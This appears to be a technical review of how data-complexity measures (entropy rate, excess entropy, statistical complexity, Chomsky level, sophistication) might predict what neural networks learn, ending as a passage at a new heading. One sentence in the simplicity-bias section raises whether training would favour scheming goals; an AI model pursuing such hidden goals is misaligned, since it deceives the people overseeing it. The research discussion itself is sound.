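# Predicting what AI models learn from the complexity of their training data

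## The question and the main measures of data complexity

Measures of data complexity are numbers or categories that describe a dataset or the process that generates it. One is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol after an observer has seen the whole past. Others describe how much information the past gives about the future, how much memory a perfect predictor needs, or the kind of grammar that can generate the data. These measures come from information theory, the theory of computation, and computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that dates from the late 1980s. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, point out that such a measure can be a property of the data itself, without reference to any class of models that might learn from it.

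The question is whether measures of data complexity can predict what internal structure a neural network acquires from its training data and how it performs on inputs unlike those it has seen. Developers mostly find this out by training a model and then testing it. A measure that predicted it before training would also be relevant to two concerns in AI safety: emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear abruptly as training or scale increases, and dangerous generalization, which is harmful behaviour in situations the model's training didn't cover.

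### Next-token prediction, loss and activations

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, a task called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

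Cross-entropy loss is the score that training pushes down. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −log₂ q bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, 0 for certainty. Over a large amount of text the average splits into two parts:

average loss = uncertainty of the next token given its context + penalty for wrong probabilities

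The penalty, whose technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. The uncertainty in the data therefore puts a floor under the average loss of every model that sees the same context, whatever its size. (Programmers usually take natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else: 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer uses the current and earlier vectors to compute an update, which it adds to the current vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values for a given input are called activations. Activations change with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can record activations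 over many inputs and study the resulting cloud of points.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. A common form is

loss(N) = L∞ + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the level that the curve approaches, and A and α come from a fit to models that researchers have already trained. Such a law can forecast the average loss of a larger model. It leaves open which abilities arrive at that loss, and its exponent comes from training runs, not from an inspection of the data.

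### Four meanings of "structure"

The claim that data shapes a model's structure is ambiguous because researchers use "structure" to mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Some researchers use "what a model learns" to mean the geometry of its activations, or how the activation vectors are arranged in space. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. In a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, the activations closely resembled a fractal calculated from the hidden Markov model. Each point in the fractal is a belief state, the probabilities an observer would assign to the hidden states given the symbols so far.

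Others mean the rule or algorithm that the network has learned. The usual evidence is the network's behaviour on inputs for which rival rules give different outputs. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. Some networks had ample capacity to fit the training data perfectly but still failed on the longer sequences. Such a network has learned a rule that matches the intended one only on short inputs. As they note, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has infinitely many possible continuations, so examples alone never determine the rule; it also depends on the network's design and the training procedure. This limits what any measure of the data could predict by itself.

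The order and speed of learning are also a separate matter. A network may learn the frequencies of single tokens early and long-distance dependencies late, and two datasets that allow the same final loss may need very different amounts of training to reach it. Detecting these differences requires tracking the loss during training.

Structure can also mean the part of what a network learns that carries over to other tasks. To test for it, researchers train a network on one kind of data, then on a second kind, and compare it with a network trained only on the second kind.

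A measure of data complexity may predict one aspect of what a model learns but not another. For example, the uncertainty of the next token determines the lowest loss that any network can reach on a source, but two sources with the same lowest loss may require very different algorithms to reach it.

### What counts as a prediction made in advance

To make a prediction, researchers have to compute the measure from the data or the generator alone, without using the trained network. Before training, they also have to name the outcome, how they will measure it, and what result would count against the prediction.

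A correlation found after the results are known is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. Suppose a team trains networks on a dozen datasets, computes twenty measures for each dataset, and reports the measure that correlates best with performance. Even if all twenty were independent of one another and unrelated to performance, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass a 5 per cent significance test. Such a correlation becomes a prediction once somebody applies it, unchanged, to data that wasn't used to find it.

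Real studies often fall between the two. Delétang and colleagues sorted their tasks by a mathematical criterion that doesn't depend on any network, and they write that this lets them forecast which network designs will generalize. But they used experiments on fifteen tasks to find where each design falls on that scale, so they are only forecasting results for other tasks. Similarly, the fractal in the transformer experiment follows from the data generator alone, but finding the slice of the residual stream that displays it requires the trained network. How much this freedom to use experimental results matters depends on the controls.

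When the process that generates the data is known, as with an artificial source with a few states, the measures below can be calculated exactly. Researchers can only estimate them for natural text, so a failed forecast may reflect a poor estimate of a good measure.

### Entropy rate and excess entropy

Take a source that emits symbols from a finite alphabet and whose statistics do not drift over time. The block entropy H(L) is the average uncertainty about a stretch of L symbols:

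H(L) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over all blocks w of length L

The difference between neighbouring block entropies, h_L = H(L) − H(L−1), is the average uncertainty about a symbol for an observer who has seen the L−1 symbols before it. As L grows, h_L never increases, and it approaches the entropy rate h, which is the randomness that remains however much context the observer has.

*Entropy Scaling And Intrinsic Memory*, an online introduction to the subject, illustrates the fall with a string that repeats 0, then 1, then the result of a new fair coin flip. Single symbols are as frequent as they would be in a series of fair coin flips, but the pair 01 occurs more often than 00, and the triples 000 and 111 never occur. The string looks almost random to an observer with a short memory, even though two of every three symbols follow a fixed rule and h is only 1/3 bit per symbol.

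In next-token prediction, h_L is the lowest average loss that any model can reach with L−1 symbols of context, and h is the lowest with unlimited context. For real text, h can only be estimated. *Entropy Scaling And Intrinsic Memory* collects published estimates for English, from Claude Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, based on human guessing, to 1.77 bits per character from a string-matching method.

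The excess entropy E measures how much there is to gain from context. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, define it as the total amount by which the short-context estimates exceed the true rate:

E = (h_1 − h) + (h_2 − h) + (h_3 − h) + …

An ideal predictor that starts a sequence with no context has a loss of h_1 on the first symbol, h_2 on the second, and so on down towards h. E is the total loss in excess of h, summed over all symbols. Crutchfield and Feldman describe E as the cost of amnesia, because a predictor that lost track of the source would incur this extra loss again.

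E also equals the mutual information between the past and the future, that is, the number of bits by which knowledge of the entire past reduces uncertainty about the entire future. The two definitions agree for a simple reason. Because the h_L add up to the block entropy, H(L) − hL approaches E, and so for long blocks H(L) ≈ E + hL. The mutual information between L past symbols and L future symbols is

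H(L) + H(L) − H(2L) ≈ (E + hL) + (E + hL) − (E + 2hL) = E

Everything that grows in proportion to length cancels, and E is what remains.

The sum can be infinite. The Thue–Morse sequence, made by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, is deterministic and has h = 0, but Crutchfield and Feldman show that its excess entropy grows logarithmically with the length examined. Bialek and colleagues, who call this quantity predictive information, distinguish sources for which it stays finite, grows logarithmically, or grows as a power of the length. In the last two cases, the growth rate becomes the useful description.

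### Causal states and statistical complexity

E measures the information that observed symbols share, not how much a predictor has to store. To measure storage, computational mechanics first groups the pasts that a predictor can treat as the same. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give identical probabilities for every possible future, so a predictor doesn't need to store which of the two occurred. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) equates the architecture of a complex system with these states.

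The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them on each symbol, make up the ε-machine of the source. Its current state and the next symbol always fix the next state. The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal states,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), summed over all causal states s

where p(s) is the share of time that the source spends in state s. C is thus an amount of memory in bits, weighted by use, and a state that hardly ever occurs adds little to it.

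Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states predict the future as well as the complete past does, and that no other set of states that predicts equally well has a lower entropy. Any set that matches them in both prediction and entropy is the same set under different labels, apart from pasts of probability zero. The proofs assume exact knowledge of the probabilities, discrete symbols and a source whose statistics do not change over time. They also concern prediction of futures of every length, so two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next few symbols but different ones for later symbols belong to different causal states. A predictor of only the next few symbols could merge those pasts without predicting any worse. A language model's loss at each position measures its prediction of one token, so the theorem by itself does not guarantee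 that a trained model keeps such pasts distinct.

Predicting a process optimally can take much more memory than generating it. Crutchfield and Feldman give the example of the simple nondeterministic source, a hidden Markov model with three states. Whenever it emits a 1, an observer knows which state it is in. Each 0 after that leaves the observer unsure between two states, with odds that depend on the number of 0s since the last 1. An optimal predictor must track these odds, so it needs infinitely many states. This need isn't apparent from the source's entropy rate of about 0.678 bits or its excess entropy of about 0.147 bits.

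C is never smaller than E. The causal state carries everything that the past reveals about the future, so E is the information that the state shares with the future:

E = C − (uncertainty about the current causal state for someone who sees the entire future)

*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) uses this gap to measure how much of a source's internal state is hidden. According to *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009), an analysis based only on mutual information can miss an arbitrarily large amount of a source's structure. Unlike E, C also depends on the direction in which the data is read. For one process with random insertions, Ellison and colleagues calculate a C of 1.52 bits forwards and 1.85 bits backwards, with E at 1.25 bits in both directions.

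### The Chomsky hierarchy

Researchers in a different tradition study which strings a source can produce at all. They rank sets of strings, called languages, by the machine that can recognize them. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this ranking in 1956. Delétang and colleagues give these examples for its four levels.

| Level | Automaton | Memory | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
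| Context-free | Push-down automaton | States plus an unlimited stack, with access to the top entry only | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States plus a bounded tape, with access to every entry | Any word written twice in a row |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

To accept 0s followed by 1s, a machine only has to remember whether a 1 has appeared yet. The second half of a palindrome repeats the first in reverse, so a stack can be used to check it, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order. If a word is instead repeated in its original order, the symbol needed first is at the bottom of the stack. A tape solves this problem because the machine can move along it to reach that symbol. Each level contains the ones below it.

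The Chomsky hierarchy does not account for probability, and it is coarse, since a machine with two states and a machine with a billion states both sit on the regular level. It also applies to rules rather than samples. Every finite set of strings is regular because a finite-state automaton can list it, so nobody can infer a rule's level from a finite dataset without assuming how the data would continue. When a network maps inputs to outputs, the relevant level is that of the mapping. In the string-reversal task of Delétang and colleagues, the possible inputs and the possible outputs each form a regular language, but reversing a string requires a stack.

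### A worked example with four binary processes

Four sources of 0s and 1s are simple enough to give exact values for every measure.

A fair coin has H(L) = L, because all blocks of a given length are equally likely. Every h_L is 1, so h = 1 and each term of E is zero. Every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one causal state and C = 0.

The alternating sequence 010101… has two possible phases, which are equally likely for an observer who arrives at a random moment. The first symbol therefore carries 1 bit of uncertainty, so h_1 = 1. It determines every later symbol, so h_2 and all later values are 0. This gives h = 0 and E = 1. The two causal states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1", each have probability 1/2, so C = 1.

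The golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1 it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it always emits 1. The even process emits 1s only in unbroken blocks of even length. Each has two causal states, A and B, and the diagrams of their ε-machines differ only in the labels on two arrows:

- In the golden mean process, state A emits 1 and stays in A with probability 1/2, or emits 0 and moves to B with probability 1/2. State B emits 1 and returns to A.
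- In the even process, state A emits 0 and stays in A with probability 1/2, or emits 1 and moves to B with probability 1/2. State B emits 1 and returns to A.

The labels play no part in how often each state occurs. The source enters B only from A, half of the time, so p(B) = p(A)/2, and since the two add up to 1, p(A) = 2/3 and p(B) = 1/3. For both processes this gives

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits

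The next symbol is a fair coin flip in A and certain in B, so for both processes

h = (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol

Even the frequencies of single symbols agree. Both processes emit 1 two thirds of the time, which makes h_1 equal to 0.918 in both.

They part at the next step. In the golden mean process the last symbol reveals the state, so one symbol of context is enough and h_2 already equals h. The sum for E has a single term:

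E = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits

In the even process, the last symbol does not always identify the state. After a 0 the state is A, but after a 1 it depends on whether the current block of 1s is odd or even in length so far, and the block may have started many symbols earlier. The estimates fall slowly, from 0.874 for h_2 to 0.792 for h_3 and 0.770 for h_4. The first four terms sum to only 0.689.

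Someone who sees the entire future of the even process can count the 1s before the next 0. An even count (zero included) means the current state is A, and an odd count means it is B. No uncertainty about the state remains, so the gap formula gives E = C exactly, or about 0.918 bits.

The same formula also gives the smaller value for the golden mean process. If the next symbol is 0, the state must be A. If it is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols cannot distinguish them because both states then lead to A. The remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 1 bit, so E = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) gives the exact expressions as log₂ 3 − 2/3 for the even process and log₂ 3 − 4/3 for the golden mean process.

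| Process | h (bits per symbol) | C (bits) | E (bits) | Chomsky level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | Regular |
| Alternating 0101… | 0 | 1 | 1 | Regular |
| Golden mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 | Regular |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | Regular |

The golden mean and even processes have the same h, C and Chomsky level, and only E distinguishes them. A predictor for the golden mean process needs only the last symbol, but one for the even process has to keep track of a running parity, because no window of fixed length is always enough. A forecast of a network's algorithm based on h and C alone would therefore be the same for both processes.

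E is also inadequate on its own. A source that emits only 0s is perfectly ordered and a fair coin is perfectly random, yet both have E = 0 and C = 0, and only h differs. Some sources can't be distinguished even with all the measures together. The repeating patterns 11000, 10000 and 10101 all have h = 0 and C = E = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Crutchfield and Feldman nonetheless found that an observer must take in a different amount of information to work out the current position in each pattern, and they introduced another measure, the transient information, to quantify this.

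E can be hard to estimate from finite data. For the even process, which has just two states, Crutchfield and Feldman estimated 0.902 bits from finite blocks, slightly below the exact 0.918. Ellison and colleagues report that even for very simple sources, estimates of E can converge too slowly to be practical, and they therefore doubt many published values. E is unlikely to be easier to estimate for natural text, which has far longer dependencies.

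Compressibility is much simpler to measure. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025) treats gzip and Lempel–Ziv compression as rough approximations of the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. Compressibility tracks randomness more than structure, because a good compressor shrinks a long sequence to about h bits per symbol. A fair coin therefore scores highest, and the golden mean and even processes get the same score as each other.

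## What theory says about data complexity and learning

Several theorems relate the properties of data to how much a predictor must remember, how quickly it can learn, and how many examples it needs. Nearly all of them concern an ideal predictor with exact probabilities or unlimited computing time. They set limits on what a neural network could do, but don't establish whether a trained network comes near those limits.

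### Why an optimal predictor must distinguish the causal states

A predictor can't merge two causal states without losing accuracy. If its memory is in the same condition after two pasts from different causal states, it has to give the same probabilities after both, and the best it can do is an average of the two correct sets. The entropy of such a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, unless the parts are identical. In the golden mean process, a predictor that merges states A and B does best by giving the symbol 1 a probability of 2/3 every time. Its loss is then 0.918 bits per symbol, compared with 0.667 for a predictor that keeps the states apart.

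Shalizi and Crutchfield use this property of mixtures to prove that the states of any optimal predictor subdivide the causal states. The predictor may store more than it needs, such as the number of symbols since the last 0, but its memory always determines the causal state. They credit a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Karl Young with the theorem that no optimal predictor can use less memory than the causal states require. The theorems do not establish how a network would encode the causal state, including whether the states would form a recognizable shape in its activations.

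They also concern futures of every length, while a language model is trained to predict the next token. This difference disappears for a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token and can't reread the text. Feng and Meng (2026) point out in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* that if two pasts lead to the same state, the network will also reach the same state after any continuation they share. It therefore gives both pasts the same next-token probabilities at every later step. If those probabilities are correct at every step, the two pasts must belong to the same causal state. The argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because it keeps vectors for the earlier tokens in its context and can work out a distinction later, when it becomes useful.

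Keeping information up to date can take much more memory than writing it down. The number of 1s among the last 512 bits fits into 10 bits of memory. But to update this count, a machine has to subtract the bit that drops out of the last 512, so it must still have that bit in memory. Feng and Meng show that a machine needs all 512 bits to keep the count exact for every possible sequence. If a typical error of 2.5 is acceptable, 47 bits are enough.

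The excess entropy E, which never exceeds C, gives a weaker limit on memory. For sources in which each block of the last R symbols corresponds to one causal state, Shalizi and Crutchfield give the exact relation:

C = E + R × h

The golden mean process has R = 1, and the numbers agree: 0.2516 + 0.6667 = 0.9183 bits.

### Prediction can need more memory than generation

Consider a source of 0s and 1s that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.55 and switches with probability 0.45. An optimal predictor has to remember the last symbol, because the next symbol's probabilities depend on it. Both symbols are equally common, so C is 1 bit, but E is only about 0.007 bits.

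A generator can produce the same sequences with less memory. Repeating with probability 0.55 is equivalent to flipping a fair coin 90 per cent of the time and copying the last symbol the other 10 per cent. The generator can make this random choice one step ahead, so it only has to store the last symbol when it is about to copy. Its three states ("flip", "copy a 0" and "copy a 1") have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of about 0.57 bits. A predictor can't do the same because it has no access to the generator's choice.

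In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017), Ruebeck, James and colleagues discuss a three-state generator of this kind, which they credit to Löhr, and construct a two-state generator with even lower entropy. They find that the gap between prediction and generation is widest when the source is almost a series of independent coin flips. *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) notes that a machine with hidden choices can be smaller than the ε-machine and still forecast optimally, but only if it receives more information than the symbols.

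This example shows a weakness in using C to predict what a network will learn. C stays at 1 bit however slight the tendency to repeat, and falls to 0 only when there is no such tendency. But here a predictor that ignores the last symbol loses only 0.007 bits per symbol, and a network with a limited training budget may never learn to make such a small improvement.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, explain that hidden Markov models whose output doesn't reveal the hidden state usually need infinitely many predictive states, as the simple nondeterministic source does. In their two-state example, the belief states form a Cantor set, the fractal that remains after repeatedly cutting the middle out of every interval. C is infinite for many such sources, so Jurgens and Crutchfield replace it with a dimension, which measures how fast the required memory grows as the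 observer tracks its beliefs more finely.

Infinite memory is necessary only for perfect prediction. For sources with two hidden states in which every transition and every symbol always has nonzero probability, Feng and Meng prove that the memory needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε). Halving the error requires a roughly constant number of extra bits, because new symbols keep correcting the belief about the hidden state and old rounding errors fade.

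The comparison between prediction and generation changes when a model generates text from its own output and its memory depends only on the text so far, because the errors at successive tokens add up. Feng and Meng show that keeping the total error over T tokens below ε then takes memory proportional to log(T/ε), which grows with the length of the text. Memory no longer depends on length if the generator can make private random choices, as in the coin example, or if the limit applies to the error per token. Cross-entropy loss measures error per token, so a model can have a low loss and still drift far from its source over a long text.

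### Predictive information and the learning curve

The results above assume that the predictor already knows the probabilities of the source. A learner has to infer them from data, and Bialek and colleagues calculate how much there is to infer. If the source has K unknown parameters, the predictive information after N observations grows as

I(N) ≈ (K/2) log₂ N bits

The factor of one half arises because the typical error in estimating a parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so N observations determine each parameter to about log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N binary digits.

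The growth rate of I(N) is the learning curve. An ideal learner that has seen N observations has an expected loss on the next one that is slightly above the entropy rate, and this excess is the amount by which the next observation increases I. For K unknown parameters it is approximately

excess loss ≈ K / (2N ln 2) bits

The simplest case is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Here K = 1, and the ideal learner estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The exact values approach the formula quickly.

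| Flips seen | Exact excess loss (bits) | Formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 | 0.00072 |

Bialek and colleagues also simulated three chains of a billion binary spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength, and the predictive information stayed constant. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so there was one parameter to learn at a time, and the predictive information grew logarithmically. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other, with many different strengths, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length. The total entropy grew almost linearly in all three chains, so it didn't distinguish them.

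If predictive information grows as N^α, with α between 0 and 1, the excess loss falls as N^(α−1). With α = 1/2, a hundred times more data makes the excess loss ten times smaller, rather than the hundred times smaller it would be with a fixed number of parameters. The scaling laws that researchers fit to language models have the same power-law form, and Bialek and colleagues saw hints that predictive information in language also grows as a power law. If so, measuring that growth in text could in principle predict how loss falls with the amount of data.

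Predictive information depends on what the learner is assumed to know beforehand. A coin of known bias has E = 0, while the predictive information of a coin of unknown bias grows without limit, even though a single record of flips looks the same in both cases. The curve also describes an ideal learner. No learner can do better on average over the possible sources, but a real network can do much worse.

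Even an ideal learner can improve abruptly. Bialek and colleagues give the example of a probability density proportional to exp(−sin αx), where α is the one unknown parameter. If α can lie anywhere in a wide range, a wrong, much larger value often fits a small sample best, because its wave oscillates fast enough to put nearly every data point near a peak. The best estimate stays wrong as data accumulates, then moves quickly to the true value. The formula with K = 1 holds eventually, but there is no uniform bound on how much data this takes.

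### Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication

The measures so far describe a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x (this K is unrelated to the number of parameters). Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Random strings have the highest values, so K(x), like compressibility, doesn't separate structure from noise.

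Sophistication is an attempt to count only the structure. It divides the description of x into a model and a remainder. In the version that Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, reviews, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and the remainder is the position of x in a list of that set, which takes log₂ |S| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

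K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance, or slack. In words, it is the length of the simplest model that still permits a nearly shortest description of x.

A string of 1,000 fair coin flips has almost no sophistication, because the model "all strings of length 1,000" is very short and the remainder is 1,000 bits. A string of 1,000 zeros also has almost none, because a very short program describes it completely. For 1,000 symbols from the golden mean process, the model is a brief statement of the rule and its probabilities, and the remainder is about 667 bits.

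*Meaningful Information* proves that strings of maximal sophistication exist, with no random remainder. Natural examples are hard to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses the mixing of two fluids, which produces intricate patterns. A short program with unlimited computing time could reproduce these patterns from simple laws and random starting data, so their sophistication may be low. A learner with limited computing time can't reproduce them this way, which motivates measures such as epiplexity.

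Sophistication is also hard to estimate. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even an approximation requires two linked searches, one for the best model and one for the best way to specify the string given that model. According to Dehghani, researchers in practice use standard model-selection criteria, which balance a model's length against its fit.

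Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue more fundamentally, in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, that many proposed definitions are unsound and that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. A string's sophistication does depend on which models the definition allows. If any program could be a model, a program that runs other programs would be a short and adequate model of every string, and no string's sophistication could exceed a fixed constant. Definitions avoid this by restricting the models, for example to finite sets or to functions that always produce an output.

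The main defence is that reasonable restrictions on the type of model lead to nearly the same result. Bédard reviews theorems showing that models in the form of finite sets, computable probability distributions or functions that always produce an output give nearly the same trade-off between the length of the model and the length of the full description. Three criteria for choosing the best model also give equivalent trade-offs. These equivalences hold up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

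That error matters because most versions of sophistication are unstable when the slack c increases by a logarithmic amount, as *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports. For some strings, such an increase reduces sophistication from nearly the full length of the string to almost nothing. The single number taken from the trade-off curve is therefore not robust, although the curve itself is. Coarse sophistication, a variant that adds the slack to the score as a penalty, is more stable. It answers the complaint about slack but not the broader doubt of Bloem and colleagues. Anyone ranking two training datasets by their sophistication should check that the order stays the same when c changes.

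### The shortest network that fits the data

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves a direct link between the simplicity of data and generalization. The data comes from a short program in a simple language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic. The learner receives random inputs with the program's outputs and chooses the network with the shortest description among all those that fit these examples exactly.

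The proof starts by converting any program in the language into a network. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no variable exceeds B, the network's description length is at most proportional to L³V² ln B. This network fits the data, so the one the learner chooses can't have a longer description.

The second step is a counting argument. There are at most about 2^s networks with descriptions of s bits. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^n of fitting n random examples. Once n is well above s/ε, any of these bad networks is unlikely to fit. For s = 1,000 bits and an error rate of 1 per cent, about 70,000 examples reduce the chance that any bad network fits to below 1 per cent.

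Their main example is a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime. After n examples, the expected error rate of the shortest network is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. About 5 per cent of the numbers up to a billion are prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. The bound falls below that error rate when n is large compared with (ln N)², which is about 430 here, although the theorem does not give the constant factor.

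The result predicts how many examples are enough from the data alone, since the length of the program determines that number. It applies to new inputs from the same range as the training inputs but, as Chatterjee and Sudijono note, not to length generalization.

The learner is also very different from gradient descent, the usual training method. Gradient descent starts with random parameters in a network of fixed size and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. It doesn't measure the network's description length or compare the network with every other one that fits the data. The theorem doesn't include a procedure for finding the shortest network.

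### Do trained networks favour simple functions?

Gradient descent might still behave somewhat like this learner if it tended towards simple functions for other reasons. Mingard, Louis and co-authors, among others, have looked for such a simplicity bias. The basic experiment is to repeatedly give a network random parameters and record which function it computes. Chatterjee and Sudijono summarize several papers in which networks with random parameters, including transformers, tended to compute functions of low complexity. They also cite two papers with similar results for networks trained by gradient descent.

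A bias of this kind could replace description length in the counting argument. A function that random parameters produce once in 2^s attempts would be treated like a network with an s-bit description. This explains generalization only if training finds each function that fits the data roughly in proportion to how often random parameters produce it. Results on untrained networks can't establish that, and researchers disagree about how closely gradient descent follows this pattern.

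It is also unclear which kind of simplicity networks favour. One of the papers that Chatterjee and Sudijono cite found that perceptrons, a very simple type of network, favour low-entropy functions, which give the same output for most inputs. Another found that certain networks, trained on Boolean functions and tested far outside the training data, learned the function with the lowest polynomial degree that fit the training data.

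These notions can disagree completely. For example, a program of a few lines can compute whether the number of 1s among 100 bits is odd, so this function has low Kolmogorov complexity. But its two outputs are equally common, which gives it the highest possible entropy, and as a polynomial it has degree 100, because it depends on the product of all the inputs. It would be forecast to be easy to learn based on program length, but hard based on entropy or degree. The same ambiguity affects arguments about whether training would favour scheming because scheming goals are simple.

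Predicting what a real network will learn therefore requires facts that aren't in the data. The network's architecture affects which distinctions it can store efficiently. Many functions fit the data, and the optimizer affects which one the network learns. Because compute is limited, training may also stop before the network has learned distinctions that barely reduce the loss, even if a perfect predictor would need them. The theorems offer a specific hypothesis to test on known sources: if a network's predictions are close to optimal, its activations should contain enough information to recover the causal state.

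## Models trained on known generators: predicting the geometry of activations

Researchers can test this hypothesis on a source they design themselves. They choose a small hidden Markov model and calculate what an ideal observer would believe about its hidden state after every possible sequence of symbols. They then train a network on the model's output, without giving it the hidden states, and check whether the network's activations contain the calculated beliefs.

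### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model consists of one table of probabilities, T(x), for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the source, when it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows the tables but sees only the symbols can write the belief state as a row b, with one probability for each hidden state. After each symbol x, the observer multiplies b by T(x) and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

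new b = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

The sum is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it, so the same calculation also gives the best next-token predictions.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, use a source with two hidden states as an illustration. With its two adjustable probabilities set to one half, the tables contain these entries:

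| Current state | Emits 1, moves to A | Emits 1, moves to B | Emits 0, moves to A | Emits 0, moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both states are equally common in the long run, so the observer starts with b = (1/2, 1/2). Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The source can only be in A now if it was there before and stayed, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It can have reached B from either state, which has a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Dividing both probabilities by their total, 3/4, gives the new belief (1/3, 2/3).

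If the second symbol is also a 1, the entry for A is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the entry for B is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Dividing both by their total of 2/3 gives (1/4, 3/4).

Each further 1 makes B more likely. A 0 makes the observer certain of A, because only B emits 0s and the source always moves to A after emitting one. After k 1s since the last 0, the belief is (1/(k+1), k/(k+1)), so two hidden states produce infinitely many belief states. They all lie on a line between certainty in A and certainty in B. With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle, and with four, a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices, and the arrangement of the points inside the simplex is called the belief-state geometry.

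### The Mess3 process

The best-known test uses a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other symbols with probability 0.075 each. If an observer starts out believing the three states are equally likely and sees an A, their probabilities become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, they become about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The earlier A still has a large effect because the source usually stays in the same state.

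Each symbol maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, shifted towards one corner. Repeating this for every sequence of symbols produces copies within copies, so the predicted geometry is a fractal.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, the transformer had four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten symbols. The team fed it every possible sequence and recorded the final residual stream at each position. They then used linear regression to map these 64 numbers to the three correct probabilities. The mean squared error between the mapped points and the predicted fractal was about 0.0004.

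A regression from 64 dimensions is flexible, so the team checked whether it could have produced the fractal from any cloud of points. When they kept the same set of beliefs but assigned them to the wrong inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80 per cent. The fractal was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, and the fit improved as the loss fell.

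These controls rule out an artefact of the regression, but Mess3 has another weakness as a test. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and any well-trained network has to produce those probabilities. The fractal might show only that the network predicts the next token well.

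### Distinctions that don't affect the next token

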